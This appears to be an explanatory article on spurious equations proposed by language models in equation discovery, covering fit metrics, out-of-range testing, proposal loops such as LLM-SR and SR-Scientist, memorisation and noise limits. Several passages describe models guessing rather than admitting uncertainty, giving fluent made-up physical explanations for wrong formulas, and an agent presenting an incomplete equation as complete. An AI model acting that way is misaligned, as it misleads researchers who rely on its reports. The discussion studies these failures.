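# Scientific hallucination in equations proposed by language models

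## What a spurious equation is, and why it is called a hallucination

Equation discovery, or symbolic regression, is the search for a formula that describes a set of measurements. Scientists have long done this by hand, and since the 1990s they have also used programs that mutate and recombine formulas and keep those that best match the data. More recently, they have used large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to propose formulas. Developers train these models on vast amounts of scientific writing, so the proposals tend to look like science. Some match the data closely but describe the system that produced it incorrectly. Such an equation is called spurious, and a language model's proposal of one is called a scientific hallucination.

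### Form, constants and fit

Suppose a student times a pendulum at five lengths between 0.6 and 1.4 metres and wants a formula for the period T, the time of one full swing there and back, in terms of the length L. The formula's form is its arrangement of variables and operations, for instance "some number times the square root of the length". Its constants are the numbers that complete it. Once the form is fixed, finding the constants is routine, because a program can adjust them until the predictions are as close as possible to the measurements. Choosing the form is harder and is most of the scientific work, because the form expresses how one quantity depends on another.

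Two candidate equations relate a pendulum's period, T, to its length, L. The first, T = a√L, is the textbook law for small swings. The second, T = bL/(c + L), rises steeply and then levels off towards a maximum, b. Biochemists use it for the speed of enzyme reactions, and it has no physical basis for a pendulum. Fitting both to the five measurements gives a = 2.005, b = 3.95 and c = 0.95. The periods below come from the textbook law, rounded to a hundredth of a second. The fitting did not use the lengths in the last two rows.

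| Length (m) | Period (s) | 2.005√L | 3.95L/(0.95 + L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| 0.8 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.81 |
| 1.0 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.03 |
| 1.2 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 1.4 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| 0.9 (new) | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| 67 (new) | 16.42 | 16.41 | 3.89 |

A fit metric turns the closeness of such columns into one number. The commonest is the mean squared error. With N measurements yᵢ and predictions ŷᵢ,

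MSE = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

On the five fitted points the square-root law has a mean squared error of about 0.00001 and the levelling-off curve one of about 0.00025, both in seconds squared. Numbers like these are hard to judge alone, since they would change if the student switched to milliseconds. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, a collection of 239 test problems for equation discovery with language models, therefore use a normalised error, which divides by the spread of the measurements around their own mean ȳ:

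NMSE = Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Zero is a perfect fit, and 1 is no better than predicting the mean every time. The familiar R², in its usual definition, is the same quantity turned upside down:

R² = 1 − NMSE

The levelling-off curve has an R² of 0.997 and the square-root law has 0.9998. Most people would accept either. A student with a hand-held stopwatch can easily be off by a tenth of a second, which is several times the largest error of the levelling-off curve. In a real classroom, the small advantage of the right formula could therefore disappear.

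Shojaee and colleagues also use a stricter criterion, accuracy to a tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1, an equation passes only if every prediction in the test set is within 10 per cent of the true value. The levelling-off curve also meets this criterion on the fitted points, where its error is always below 2 per cent.

### Testing inside and outside the range of the data

An in-range test uses new data from the same range of conditions as the old. The row for 0.9 metres is one example, and the wrong formula passes with an error of about 1 per cent. Testing on a random fifth of the measurements, set aside before fitting, is common in machine learning. It is also an in-range test, however carefully the researcher keeps those points hidden.

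An out-of-range test checks an equation under conditions that the fitting data did not cover. Léon Foucault's pendulum in the Panthéon in Paris was 67 metres long, which gives it a period of a little over 16 seconds. The levelling-off curve predicts a period below 3.95 seconds for a pendulum of any length.

*Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports in-range and out-of-range errors for fourteen equation-discovery programs on five problems. On the growth of *E. coli* bacteria, GP-GOMEA, a program that uses no language model, had an error of 0.37 in range and 45 out of range. On an oscillator problem, the error of LLM-SR, which does use one, rose a thousandfold, from 0.000011 to 0.011. The size of the increase can mislead, because on the same oscillator the error of PySR, another conventional program, grew about four million times but still reached only 0.000026,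 far below LLM-SR's. It matters more whether the out-of-range error is small enough for the intended use, and how far out the test went.

### Where the term comes from

Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026) named this risk "scientific hallucination" in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, which presents a method that scores a candidate equation term by term. The paper ends with an impact statement on the possible consequences of the work, where scientific hallucination is the main ethical concern. A language model can propose an equation that is mathematically elegant and matches a small dataset well, but is "scientifically spurious". Saveliev and colleagues add that users might mistake such an equation for a validated causal law. Their test problems include cancer treatment, the spread of COVID-19 and genomics, where that mistake could hurt people. The impact statement doesn't estimate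 how often language models propose such equations.

Two other groups proposed closely related ideas in the same year. Xiao and colleagues describe "pseudo-equations", which fit the observations well but are inconsistent with fundamental scientific principles. They also define them mathematically as equations whose average error on the sample is close to zero but whose expected error, the average over everything the source of the data could produce, is large. The two definitions do not quite match, because the expected error in the theorem Xiao and colleagues build on concerns new data from the same source as the old, and so corresponds to an in-range test. The levelling-off curve has a small expected error between 0.6 and 1.4 metres, so it is not a pseudo-equation by the mathematical definition, although it contradicts elementary mechanics. The verbal definition is more useful, and it also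 applies to the output of any program, with or without a language model.

Alfred and Sundararaghavan (2026), in *From Data to Theory*, use the phrase "plausible hallucination" for scientifically incorrect equations that pass the standard metrics. They built an agent, a language model that plans and runs its own analysis, to fit equations in materials science. In their example, the agent reproduced a known equation with pieces missing, and the R² of this version differed from that of the complete equation by 0.0006. They distinguish this from "pure fabrication", where the agent makes up a form with no scientific basis. An expert may well question a strange form, but has little reason to recheck one that is nearly correct.

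### Neighbouring errors

The most familiar kind of hallucination is an invented fact. *Position* (2025), a paper on scientific reasoning with models that handle both images and text, lists a wrong physical constant, an incorrect chemical property and a fabricated citation as examples. A reader can check these in a table or a library. A spurious equation for a new dataset is harder to check, because no table contains the right equation and the measurements appear to support the wrong one.

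Overfitting is an older problem. A formula with enough constants can fit the random errors in the data as well as the pattern. For example, a polynomial with five constants will pass exactly through all five pendulum measurements, stopwatch errors included. New measurements from the same range usually reveal the problem, because the random errors do not repeat. Some spurious equations are overfitted, but the levelling-off curve is not. It has two constants and a good in-range score, so the ordinary precautions against overfitting would not rule it out.

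People also use some formulas that they know are inexact. Engineers describe the growth of fatigue cracks in metal with the Paris law, da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, in which da/dN is the crack's growth per loading cycle, ΔK measures the range of stress at its tip, and C and m are constants of the material. The law holds only for the stable middle stage of growth, so Alfred and Sundararaghavan had their agent pick out that stage before fitting. The Paris law is not considered spurious, because engineers state it together with the range where it holds. The square-root law for pendulums is also an approximation, good for small swings.

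Whether a formula is an approximation or a spurious equation depends partly on what is claimed for it. For lengths between 0.6 and 1.4 metres, 3.95L/(0.95 + L) gives a pendulum's period to within 2 per cent, and it is accurate to present it that way. The formula is spurious if it is presented as the law of the pendulum, with 3.95 seconds as a physical ceiling. The agent's incomplete equation in materials science could also have passed as a fair approximation if the agent had presented it as one. Saveliev and colleagues are careful about this with their own equation for how strongly RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, pauses at known pause sites. They recommend reading it as an "interpretable approximation" that suggests hypotheses to test, not as an exact mechanism.

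The claim is only part of what makes an equation spurious. Scientists often don't know the limits of a good law until it fails at some extreme, and that failure doesn't make the law spurious. The other part is mechanism, meaning the parts of a system and the interactions between them that produce the observed relation. The square root in the pendulum's law follows from gravity acting on a swinging weight. Nothing in a pendulum limits its period, so the constant b, which is a real maximum speed for an enzyme, has no physical meaning for a pendulum.

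### What a language model adds

Programs fitted wrong formulas long before language models existed, and the results of Xiao and colleagues show that they still do. A conventional program usually works only with the numbers, without information about whether a column holds lengths or drug doses, and the formulas it returns can look arbitrary. A language model also receives the scientific context. Each task in LLM-SRBench describes the problem and the meaning of every variable, because the reason for using a language model is that it can draw on this knowledge.

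Variable names strongly influence which equation a model proposes. Shojaee and colleagues found that on well-known physics equations models often succeed by recitation: they recall a formula from the training text that matches the variable names and description, and hardly use the data. For the pendulum, this would produce the right answer at once. But if the same five pairs of numbers were labelled "nutrient concentration" and "growth rate", the levelling-off curve would be the natural proposal, with the same R² as before. Recitation can therefore produce the wrong form when a system differs from the textbook case.

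A language model can also give a fluent explanation of its equation. If asked why a pendulum's period should level off, it could write a paragraph about air resistance on a longer string and rename b "limiting period". Readers have good reason to take a recognisable form, named constants and a physical explanation as signs that somebody understood the system, because for most of the history of science, producing them required that understanding. But a language model can draw all three from the same text as the formula, in which case they add no evidence beyond the five measurements.

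### Whether "hallucination" is the right word

The programmer Simon Willison, quoting the digital-literacy researcher Mike Caulfield, complains that people now apply "hallucination" to any mistake a model makes, when it first described a strange and mostly non-human kind of behaviour. Caulfield calls the word "nearly worthless". The literature on equations partly supports him. Saveliev and colleagues warn about spurious equations, but they also describe a model as "hallucinating" when it discards a term that the data support. To be useful, the word needs a definition that excludes some errors.

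A recent account in the philosophy of science defines an output of generative AI as a hallucination if it meets three conditions. First, the output misrepresents the system under study when read the way scientists normally read outputs of that kind. Second, nobody introduced the distortion on purpose. Third, the distortion came from the model's own generating process, not from faulty data. The second condition excludes idealisations, since a physicist who ignores friction knows what the formula leaves out and allows for it. The third excludes errors such as a wrong constant that comes from a badly marked ruler. The levelling-off curve that a language model proposed as the law of the pendulum meets all three conditions. It would still meet them after somebody spotted the error, because the definition does not require that anyone be fooled.

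This definition judges an equation by how the physical system behaves, rather than by whether it matches the model's training data. Using the training data would misclassify equations in both directions. A correct equation that nobody had written down before would count as a hallucination because it could not be in the data, while a wrong equation in a familiar form would pass. The levelling-off curve, for example, appears in many biochemistry textbooks, but it is wrong here because pendulums don't behave that way.

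The category "exploratory hallucination" in *Position* has the same problem. It covers novel, plausible-sounding hypotheses that the data do not yet support. By that definition, a good new hypothesis is a hallucination until an experiment supports it, so "untested" seems a better term.

Judging an output against the system requires some knowledge of the system that doesn't come from the model. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, sometimes draws a compact fold for a stretch of protein that has no stable shape. Biochemists already know that such stretches tend to stay loose and exposed to the surrounding water, so the program's designers can counter the error by favouring exposure when the program ranks candidate structures. Checking is even easier with test collections such as LLM-SRBench, because their builders wrote the true equations themselves.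 A researcher with measurements from a poorly understood system has neither kind of knowledge, and may be unable to tell a spurious equation from a discovery until someone learns more about the system or runs a new experiment.

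## How a language model arrives at an equation, and where errors enter

Many systems that use a language model to discover equations run a proposal loop. The model proposes the form of an equation, an ordinary program fits the constants and calculates a score, and equations with good scores go back to the model as examples for its next attempt. *LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) described an early version of this loop, using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Both models are long out of date, but researchers still use LLM-SR as a point of comparison, and its steps show where a wrong equation can enter.

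### What the model reads

The prompt in LLM-SR has four parts, in order: an instruction to complete a piece of code while considering the physical meaning of the variables, a short description of the scientific problem, the code that will fit and score the answer, and earlier equations to improve on. At the start of the search, the only earlier equation is a simple linear one.

The four parts do not include the measurements, which influence the model only through the examples, because equations that fit well are more likely to be included as examples. The first proposals therefore depend on the words in the description and on what the model learned in training. Some newer systems do show data to the model. The prompt template in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) has room for up to 100 rows of measurements next to the meanings of the variables.

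In LLM-SR, the model can therefore recite a wrong form from the description and variable names before any measurement influences it. Partial recall is harder to notice. Chemists often write the rate at which a substance reacts as kA², where A is its concentration. Shojaee and colleagues built the test collection LLM-SRBench by combining familiar terms like this one with invented ones, such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴), which slows the reaction at high concentrations. With β = 1, the two terms differ by less than 1 per cent when A is below 0.3, but by a factor of two at A = 1. A model that proposes kA² has recalled a real rate law but missed the slowing at high concentrations. The materials-science agent of Alfred and Sundararaghavan made this kind of error with the Kuhn equation.

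The loop also gives the model no way to decline. The instruction is to complete the code, and LLM-SR returns the best-scoring equation, however poor. Training may already have pushed the model towards answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure, and developers who train for high scores will end up with models that guess.

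### From a form to a fitted equation

The model writes its proposal as a short Python function, with placeholders where the constants belong. For the levelling-off curve, the important line would be:

`return params[0] * L / (params[1] + L)`

Shojaee and colleagues call this a skeleton. LLM-SR runs each skeleton, discards any that crash or take too long, and passes the rest to a standard fitting program. For equations with few constants, the program usually uses BFGS, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the constants to reduce the error.

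Because the work is divided this way, the model does not have to invent numbers. But a fitting program that only takes steps that reduce the error can stop at the wrong values, and then a correct form gets a bad score. Suppose the true relation is y = sin(5t), with measurements from t = 0 to t = 10, and the model correctly proposes sin(ωt). The error falls steadily towards zero only if the program's first guess for ω is between about 4.55 and 5.45. From a first guess of 1, the program would probably settle in one of many local minima where the error is still large, and the loop would discard the correct form. LLM-SR faces this risk because one of its test problems, an oscillator, contains a term of this type.

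A system's performance can therefore depend on its fitting program as well as its language model. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a paper about another equation-searching agent, replaced the BFGS procedure in both LLM-SR and its successor SR-Scientist with a shared one, so that every system in its comparisons fitted constants in the same way.

Fitting can also hide a missing variable. If the student had started every swing of the pendulum at 60 degrees, too wide for the textbook small-swing law, each period would have been about 7 per cent longer. A model that produced only that law would still get an excellent score, because the fitting program would raise the constant from 2.005 to about 2.15. The equation would then predict the wrong period for every other size of swing, and the score would not show that a variable was missing.

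### The score, and what the loop remembers

LLM-SR scores each equation by its negative mean squared error, so higher is better. The loop stores good equations in several separate populations, or islands, which all start from the same linear formula. *AgenticEvolve* ran the loop with ten islands, and each prompt contained two example equations and asked for four new ones. A new equation joins an island only if it scores higher than the best one already there.

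To choose examples for the next prompt, the loop picks an island at random and groups the equations on it by score. It then draws a group, with probability

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where sᵢ is the group's average score and τ is a setting called the temperature. With two groups that score −1 and −2, a temperature of 1 gives the better group a 73 per cent chance. At a temperature of 0.1 its chance is above 99.99 per cent. Within the group, the loop favours shorter equations.

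The islands keep the search varied, since one early success could otherwise fill every prompt. Within a single island, though, a wrong equation can shut out the right one. Suppose an island begins with a straight line for the pendulum data from the previous section, and the model then proposes the levelling-off curve. The curve beats the line, so it goes into a later prompt as an example to improve on. An obvious improvement is to add another term, which gives T = bL/(c + L) + dL. The model proposes the square-root law only after that.

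| Proposal, in order | Mean squared error (s²) | Joins the island? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 + 1.025L | 0.00041 | starting equation |
| 3.95L/(0.95 + L) | 0.00025 | yes |
| 1.87L/(0.36 + L) + 0.632L | 0.000011 | yes |
| 2.005√L | 0.000013 | no |

The model proposes the correct law last, and LLM-SR doesn't add it to the island because the extended curve has a better score. The measurements have rounding errors of up to 0.005 seconds, and the extended curve has three constants that can be adjusted to fit those errors. For Foucault's 67-metre pendulum, the extended curve predicts a period of 44 seconds, but the true period is about 16 seconds. The preference for short equations doesn't help, because it applies only to equations already on the island. Even if another island found the square root, LLM-SR would still return the extended curve, which has the best score overall.

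Xiao and colleagues argue that proposal loops reinforce early wrong equations by using them as examples for later ones. Measuring this effect directly would require planting a wrong equation among the early examples and counting how often its terms appear in the final equations, compared with runs without the planted equation. The evidence from LLM-SR's successors is less direct and comes from experiments that change what a system stores in memory.

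### Letting an agent look at the data

*SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) gives the language model more to do than LLM-SR, where the model only writes equations and fixed code controls everything else. SR-Scientist is an agent with two tools. One runs any code the model writes to analyse the measurements. The other takes a skeleton, fits its constants with BFGS as before and reports the error. The agent chooses when to use each tool, for up to 25 turns in a round and up to 40 rounds. Each round after the first starts with the best equations found so far and a target for the average percentage error, which gets stricter once the agent has met it.

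An agent with access to the data can work out a form it has not seen before. In the pendulum data, it could calculate the slope of the logarithm of the period against the logarithm of the length. The slope stays close to 0.5, as expected for a square root. For the levelling-off curve, it would fall from about 0.6 at the shortest length to 0.4 at the longest. The agent could also examine the residuals, the differences between measurement and prediction. The levelling-off curve gives periods that are too short at both ends and too long for some lengths in between, a regular pattern that suggests a wrong form. Neither method would work on five measurements with stopwatch errors of a tenth of a second.

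Xia and colleagues tested SR-Scientist on the part of LLM-SRBench whose equations contain invented terms. They counted a problem as solved if the predictions, excluding the worst 5 per cent, were within 1 per cent of the true values. With OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, SR-Scientist solved 64 per cent of the problems, and LLM-SR solved 28 per cent with the same model and a comparable limit of 1,000 model calls. PySR, a conventional search that uses no language model, solved 29 per cent, though it could try 100,000 equations per problem. So with this model LLM-SR did no better than PySR, and most of the improvement came from how SR-Scientist used the model. The gain was much smaller with the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B, with which SR-Scientist solved 49 per cent and LLM-SR 41 per cent.

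Despite its freedom, the agent still tries to reduce the error on its measurements, and at the end it submits the equation that fits them best. If it finds a pattern in the residuals, it can correct the equation's form or add a term that absorbs the pattern, and either change will reduce the error. Xia and colleagues also tried managing the agent's stored equations with an evolutionary method instead of retrieving the best ones, but saw no significant improvement. A more varied memory might have helped if reinforcement of early errors were a large problem for this agent. The result is only weak evidence that it isn't, because a 25-turn round gives the agent plenty of opportunity to abandon the stored equations.

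Xia and colleagues went on to train a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The reward for an equation with percentage error s was

R = (log s_max − log s) / (log s_max − log s_goal)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. If s_max is 100 per cent and s_goal is 0.1 per cent, an equation with an error of 1 per cent earns two thirds of the full reward. The share of problems the model solved rose from 32 to 41 per cent. Since the reward depends on error alone, a spurious equation with an error of 0.1 per cent earns as much as the true one. The researchers did calculate it on data that the agent had not seen, but this was still an in-range test. The practice equations came from a language model that they had asked for plausible relationships between variables. This could strengthen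 a preference for familiar forms, though the benchmark's invented terms would have penalised a very strong one.

### Recall or inference

A correctly recalled equation is still correct, but success by recall is weak evidence of how a system will perform on data whose equation appears in no textbook. Researchers have therefore tried to find out how much of these systems' success comes from recall.

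Until recently, the usual test problems came from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, whose equations appear in many textbooks and web pages. LLM-SR reached low errors on these problems within 20 rounds. In the LLM-SR paper, Shojaee and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a model. Mixtral's perplexity was lower for the Feynman problems than for new problems they had written. They concluded that the models had memorised many of the Feynman equations.

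LLM-SRBench was a response to this. Of its 239 problems, 111 are known laws in unusual form, called LSR-Transform. To make each one, Shojaee and colleagues solved a Feynman equation for one of its input variables. For the pendulum, this would mean asking for the length in terms of the period. The physics and the variables stay the same, but the formula looks less familiar. They kept the new equations about as long as the originals, so that length would not explain any difference in difficulty. The other 128 problems, called LSR-Synth, combine known terms with invented ones in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. Two experts checked that these equations were plausible.

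The systems in the first tests used three small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini. Their best symbolic accuracy was 31.5 per cent (35 of 111) on the rewritten laws and 28.1 per cent on the problems with invented terms. Symbolic accuracy here measures only whether an equation's form is correct, because the comparison removes the constants first. GPT-4o judged whether two forms were equivalent, and on a sample of 130 problems it disagreed with human judges on about seven.

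The researchers then compared how the search progressed when Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, proposed equations for 100 original Feynman problems and for LLM-SRBench. On the Feynman problems, the error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, and the equations had the right form much more often than on LLM-SRBench. A search would be expected to reduce the error gradually, so the sudden drop suggests that the model had already memorised the equations. The comparison is strongest for LLM-SRBench's rewritten laws, which involve the same physics as the originals and are similar in length. It probably overstates the difference, though, because the researchers had removed any rewritten law that a language model could find without data. Some such laws remained, since GPT-4o-mini still gave the right form for 7 per cent of the rewritten laws in a separate test without measurements.

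Later models do much better on those laws, but the reason is less clear. Xia and colleagues left LSR-Transform out of their evaluation because SR-Scientist reached a sufficiently small error on nearly half of its problems in the first round. They suspected memorisation. A capable model could recall the original law and rearrange it using school algebra. But SR-Scientist's first round can include 25 turns of data analysis, so it could also have inferred the equations from the data. LLM-SRBench itself, public since 2025, may also be in newer models' training data.

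The gap between familiar and rewritten equations was still visible in August 2026. *InsightSR* (2026) recovered 95 per cent of the Feynman equations exactly. On LSR-Transform, it predicted values to within 10 per cent on 80 per cent of problems. An exactly recovered equation would normally meet that looser standard too, so it probably recovered no more than 80 per cent of the LSR-Transform equations exactly.

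### Taking away the words

A more direct way to separate recall from inference is to remove the scientific context and measure how much performance falls. Researchers at Tsinghua University did this with SRHarness, a system for equation-discovery agents. *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced), describes the system and its results. SRHarness provides ready-made tools for analysis, fitting and search, keeps a permanent record of candidate equations with the evidence for each, and controls when a search continues, branches, restarts or stops.

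With DeepSeek-v4-flash, SRHarness recovered the right form for 93.69 per cent of the rewritten laws in LSR-Transform. The researchers then made an anonymised version that left out the scientific background and the meanings of the variables. They also ran SR-Scientist and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which they ran once with the same DeepSeek model and once with the stronger GPT-5.5. The table gives the percentages, with the number of problems out of 111 in brackets.

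| System | With context | Anonymised |
|---|---|---|
| SRHarness | 93.69% (104) | 72.97% (81) |
| SR-Scientist | 62.16% (69) | 39.64% (44) |
| Codex, same DeepSeek model | – | 20.72% (23) |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | – | 68.47% (76) |

Without the words, SRHarness solved 23 fewer problems and SR-Scientist 25 fewer. SRHarness still solved more than three quarters as many problems as before with only columns of numbers to work from, which is hard to explain by recitation from variable names. SRHarness and Codex used the same DeepSeek model and so had the same textbook knowledge, but SRHarness recovered 58 more equations. The extra ones must have come from its tools and record-keeping. GPT-5.5 made up most of that difference without those tools or record-keeping.

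The count of 23 lost problems could overstate recall, because some of them may have depended on reasoning from context. A scientist who knows that a variable is an angle will reasonably try a sine, and a model that does the same is applying knowledge, even if it has never seen the particular equation. The count could also understate recall, because anonymising the variables leaves the numbers unchanged, and a model may still recognise a familiar form from them, for example when one column falls with the square of another. The test therefore shows that the words matter for a substantial minority of problems, but not how often a model uses them to reason and how often to recall an equation.

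Asking the model where an equation came from is not a reliable alternative. The prompt template in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* requires the model to cite a pattern in the data, the record of earlier rounds, or the scientific context as the source of each mathematical operation it selects. The template has no option for an equation remembered from training. Even if it did, the model would generate that label too, so the label might not reflect the operation's actual source.

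The Tsinghua group also removed parts of SRHarness one at a time, and two of these experiments are relevant to how early errors get reinforced. When the agent could see only the best formula so far, instead of a range of candidates, recovery on the anonymised problems fell from about 74 to 67 per cent. This fits the idea that an agent with a narrow memory keeps searching near its current best formula. But very frequent restarts, which should free the agent from its early mistakes, lowered recovery by the same amount, according to 机器之心. The agent seems to lose useful work along with the errors. The group did not track particular wrong equations in either experiment.

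An agent can also recover the right form of an equation without identifying the mechanism behind it. MechBench, a test from the same group, separately measures whether agents can explain the equations they find, and they often cannot.

### Discoveries and hallucinations from the same source

A language model cannot propose a new law by recall alone. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) links correct new proposals to the same property of the training data that earlier work had linked to hallucination.

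That property is the monofact rate, the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data divided by the number of documents. It estimates how much the data leaves out, much as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to find new ones. Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024 that a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things occur, must produce false statements at about the monofact rate or higher. Their proof assumed that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, new true statements are so rare among the false ones that discovery is practically impossible.

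Uzunoglu and colleagues replaced this assumption with a more realistic one. They placed a "frontier" of candidates between what is known and what is arbitrary. Existing knowledge makes these candidates plausible but doesn't settle whether they are true. Each has a probability between α and β of being true, so the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations on the frontier is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every plausible candidate has a chance of between 10 and 20 per cent, a model will produce, on average, between four and nine hallucinations for each discovery. A more cautious model could improve the ratio by proposing only candidates that are almost certainly true, but its discoveries would be less new.

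The researchers trained models from two open-weight families on datasets with different monofact rates. The models proposed chemical formulas for materials with given properties in one task, and changes to DNA sequences that would give a desired pattern of gene regulation in the other. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the model's training data ended. More monofacts led to more discoveries in both tasks, and the diversity of the training data did not explain this effect. The effect weakened when repeated training on the same data made the models less well calibrated.

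Neither task involved equations, which differ from chemical formulas in ways that could matter. Equations have constants to fit, and many slightly different forms can describe the same data. The theoretical ratio also applies to a model's raw proposals, before anyone checks them. In a proposal loop, scoring then removes most candidates, which should considerably raise the proportion of good ones, but the hallucinations that remain also fit the data.

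## Why a wrong equation can fit as well as the right one

A wrong equation can score well for five reasons. The data may cover too narrow a range, or the fitted constants may make up for a missing term. The noise may be larger than the difference between the candidates' predictions. A long search may turn up equations that fit by chance. Several mechanisms may also produce exactly the same observations, in which case even perfect data cannot distinguish them.

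### A narrow range of data

Suppose ten animals reach an island, and the population N after t years follows the logistic law:

N(t) = 1000/(1 + 99e^(−t))

An animal population grows almost exponentially at first, slows as food and space run short, and stops growing at 1,000 animals. A researcher counts the population five times in the first two years, and a language model proposes exponential growth, N = 10e^t. The last column of the table gives the same law after a program has fitted its two constants to the five counts.

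| Years | True population | 10e^t | 10.21e^(0.9595t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 16.4 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 26.7 | 27.2 | 26.7 |
| 1.5 | 43.3 | 44.8 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 69.5 | 73.9 | 69.6 |
| 5 (new) | 600 | 1,484 | about 1,240 |
| 10 (new) | 996 | 220,265 | about 150,000 |

Even without being fitted, the wrong law has an R² of about 0.990 on the five counts. After ten years it predicts about 220,000 animals on an island that can feed 1,000. The law is biologically wrong because it puts no limit on growth, so each animal reproduces as fast in a crowd as it did when there were only ten animals.

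The mistake is barely visible in the counts because the island was never crowded while the researcher was there. Under the logistic law, growth per animal is proportional to 1 − N/1000. In the first two years N stays below 70, so crowding slows growth by at most 7 per cent. Exponential growth is a good approximation to logistic growth when the population is far below its limit, as *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) notes. The relative error of 10e^t is 0.01(e^t − 1), which is 6 per cent after two years and 147 per cent after five.

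Even a curve with a limit can give a badly wrong forecast. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, studied forecasts from S-shaped curves such as the logistic. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate and very little about the final level, and the reverse is true after the midpoint. One of their examples is a July 2020 forecast that COVID-19 infections worldwide would total 14.12 million. By September 2021 the count was already at least ten times higher.

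An equation's predictions outside the data therefore depend on something other than the data. Morina and Holler (2024), in *On uniqueness in structured model learning*, proved a version of this for physical models with some parts learned from measurements. With complete, noiseless measurements, the learned parts reproduce the true behaviour in the states the system visited. Elsewhere, their behaviour depends on the regularisation, a rule the researcher chose for preferring some solutions over others. In a proposal loop, predictions outside the data similarly depend on the form the language model chooses for the equation.

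### Constants that absorb a missing term

Fitting the constants makes the wrong law look much better. Its R² rises from 0.990 to 0.9999, although it still predicts about 150,000 animals after ten years. As crowding increases over the period of the counts, the true growth rate per animal falls from 0.99 to 0.93 a year. The fitted constant, 0.9595, lies between those values and so absorbs the effect of crowding.

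Fitting an incomplete model gives its constants the values that bring the model closest to the real system. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020), a paper on models of the heart's electrical activity, calls these "pseudo-true" values. More data only increases the researcher's confidence in them. With thousands of counts from the same two years, a program could report a growth rate of 0.96 with a tiny margin of error, and the equation would still lack the limit on growth.

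The compromise depends on where the data come from, so a researcher can look for it. If an equation is complete, its constants should agree when a program fits them separately to data from different conditions. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) describes incompatible values as a sign of a wrong model. On the island, fitting the exponential law gives a growth rate of 0.97 for the first two years, 0.82 for the next two and 0.41 for the two after that. The same check would expose the small-swing pendulum law fitted to wide swings. But it requires data from a range wide enough for the missing term to change, and the researcher with five early counts doesn't have that.

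### Noise larger than the difference

The fitted exponential is within about a quarter of an animal of the true value at all five counts, but the researcher can only record whole numbers (10, 16, 27, 43 and 69). If a program refits the exponential to these rounded counts, rounding alone makes the wrong equation fit slightly better than the right one. Its mean squared error is 0.098, compared with 0.104 for the true law with its true constants.

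A logistic curve with fitted constants fits better than both, with an error of 0.051. It can always match the exponential, because an exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high limit. But even with the right form, the fitted limit is about 760 animals instead of 1,000, and the limit is the constant that matters most for the long-term forecast.

With enough noise, the right form becomes impossible to identify. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) generated data from known equations, added random errors and checked whether any other equation accounted for the data better than the true one. For one equation with two inputs, they made 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level. When the errors had a standard deviation below about 0.6, the true equation was always the best. Above that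 level, a wrong equation was better on some datasets, and above 2, on almost all of them. At still higher noise, most of the best equations were trivial, such as a constant.

Their estimate of the noise level where identification fails is approximately

s = √( N⟨δ²⟩ / (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N) )

N is the number of data points, ⟨δ²⟩ is how much the true equation's output varies over the range of the data, and k is the number of constants in that equation. Δ measures how much less plausible the equation's form was, before seeing the data, than the simplest possible form. Above this threshold, no method can reliably find the true equation from the data alone. The real threshold may be lower, because the estimate considers only the simplest rival. More data raises the threshold, and so does a wider range if the output varies more over it.

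Testing an equation on new data from the same range does not reveal this failure. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found that at high noise the wrong equations still predicted new data about as well as any equation could, because noise caused nearly all of the prediction error. Predictions were worst near the threshold, where the true equation was selected for only some of the datasets.

### Many candidates and one dataset

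A search can also find a wrong equation that fits by luck. Suppose each wrong candidate has a 1 per cent chance of passing some threshold of fit, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 passes is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

On average, three wrong equations will pass. If the right equation is also among the candidates and passes, the researcher has about four equations to choose from, and only one is correct. To bring the chance of any false pass back to 5 per cent, the threshold would have to give each wrong candidate only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of passing.

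In practice, a language model's proposals are often variants of each other and tend to pass or fail together, so 300 proposals may amount to far fewer independent chances. But searches are often much longer. PySR, for example, could try 100,000 equations per problem.

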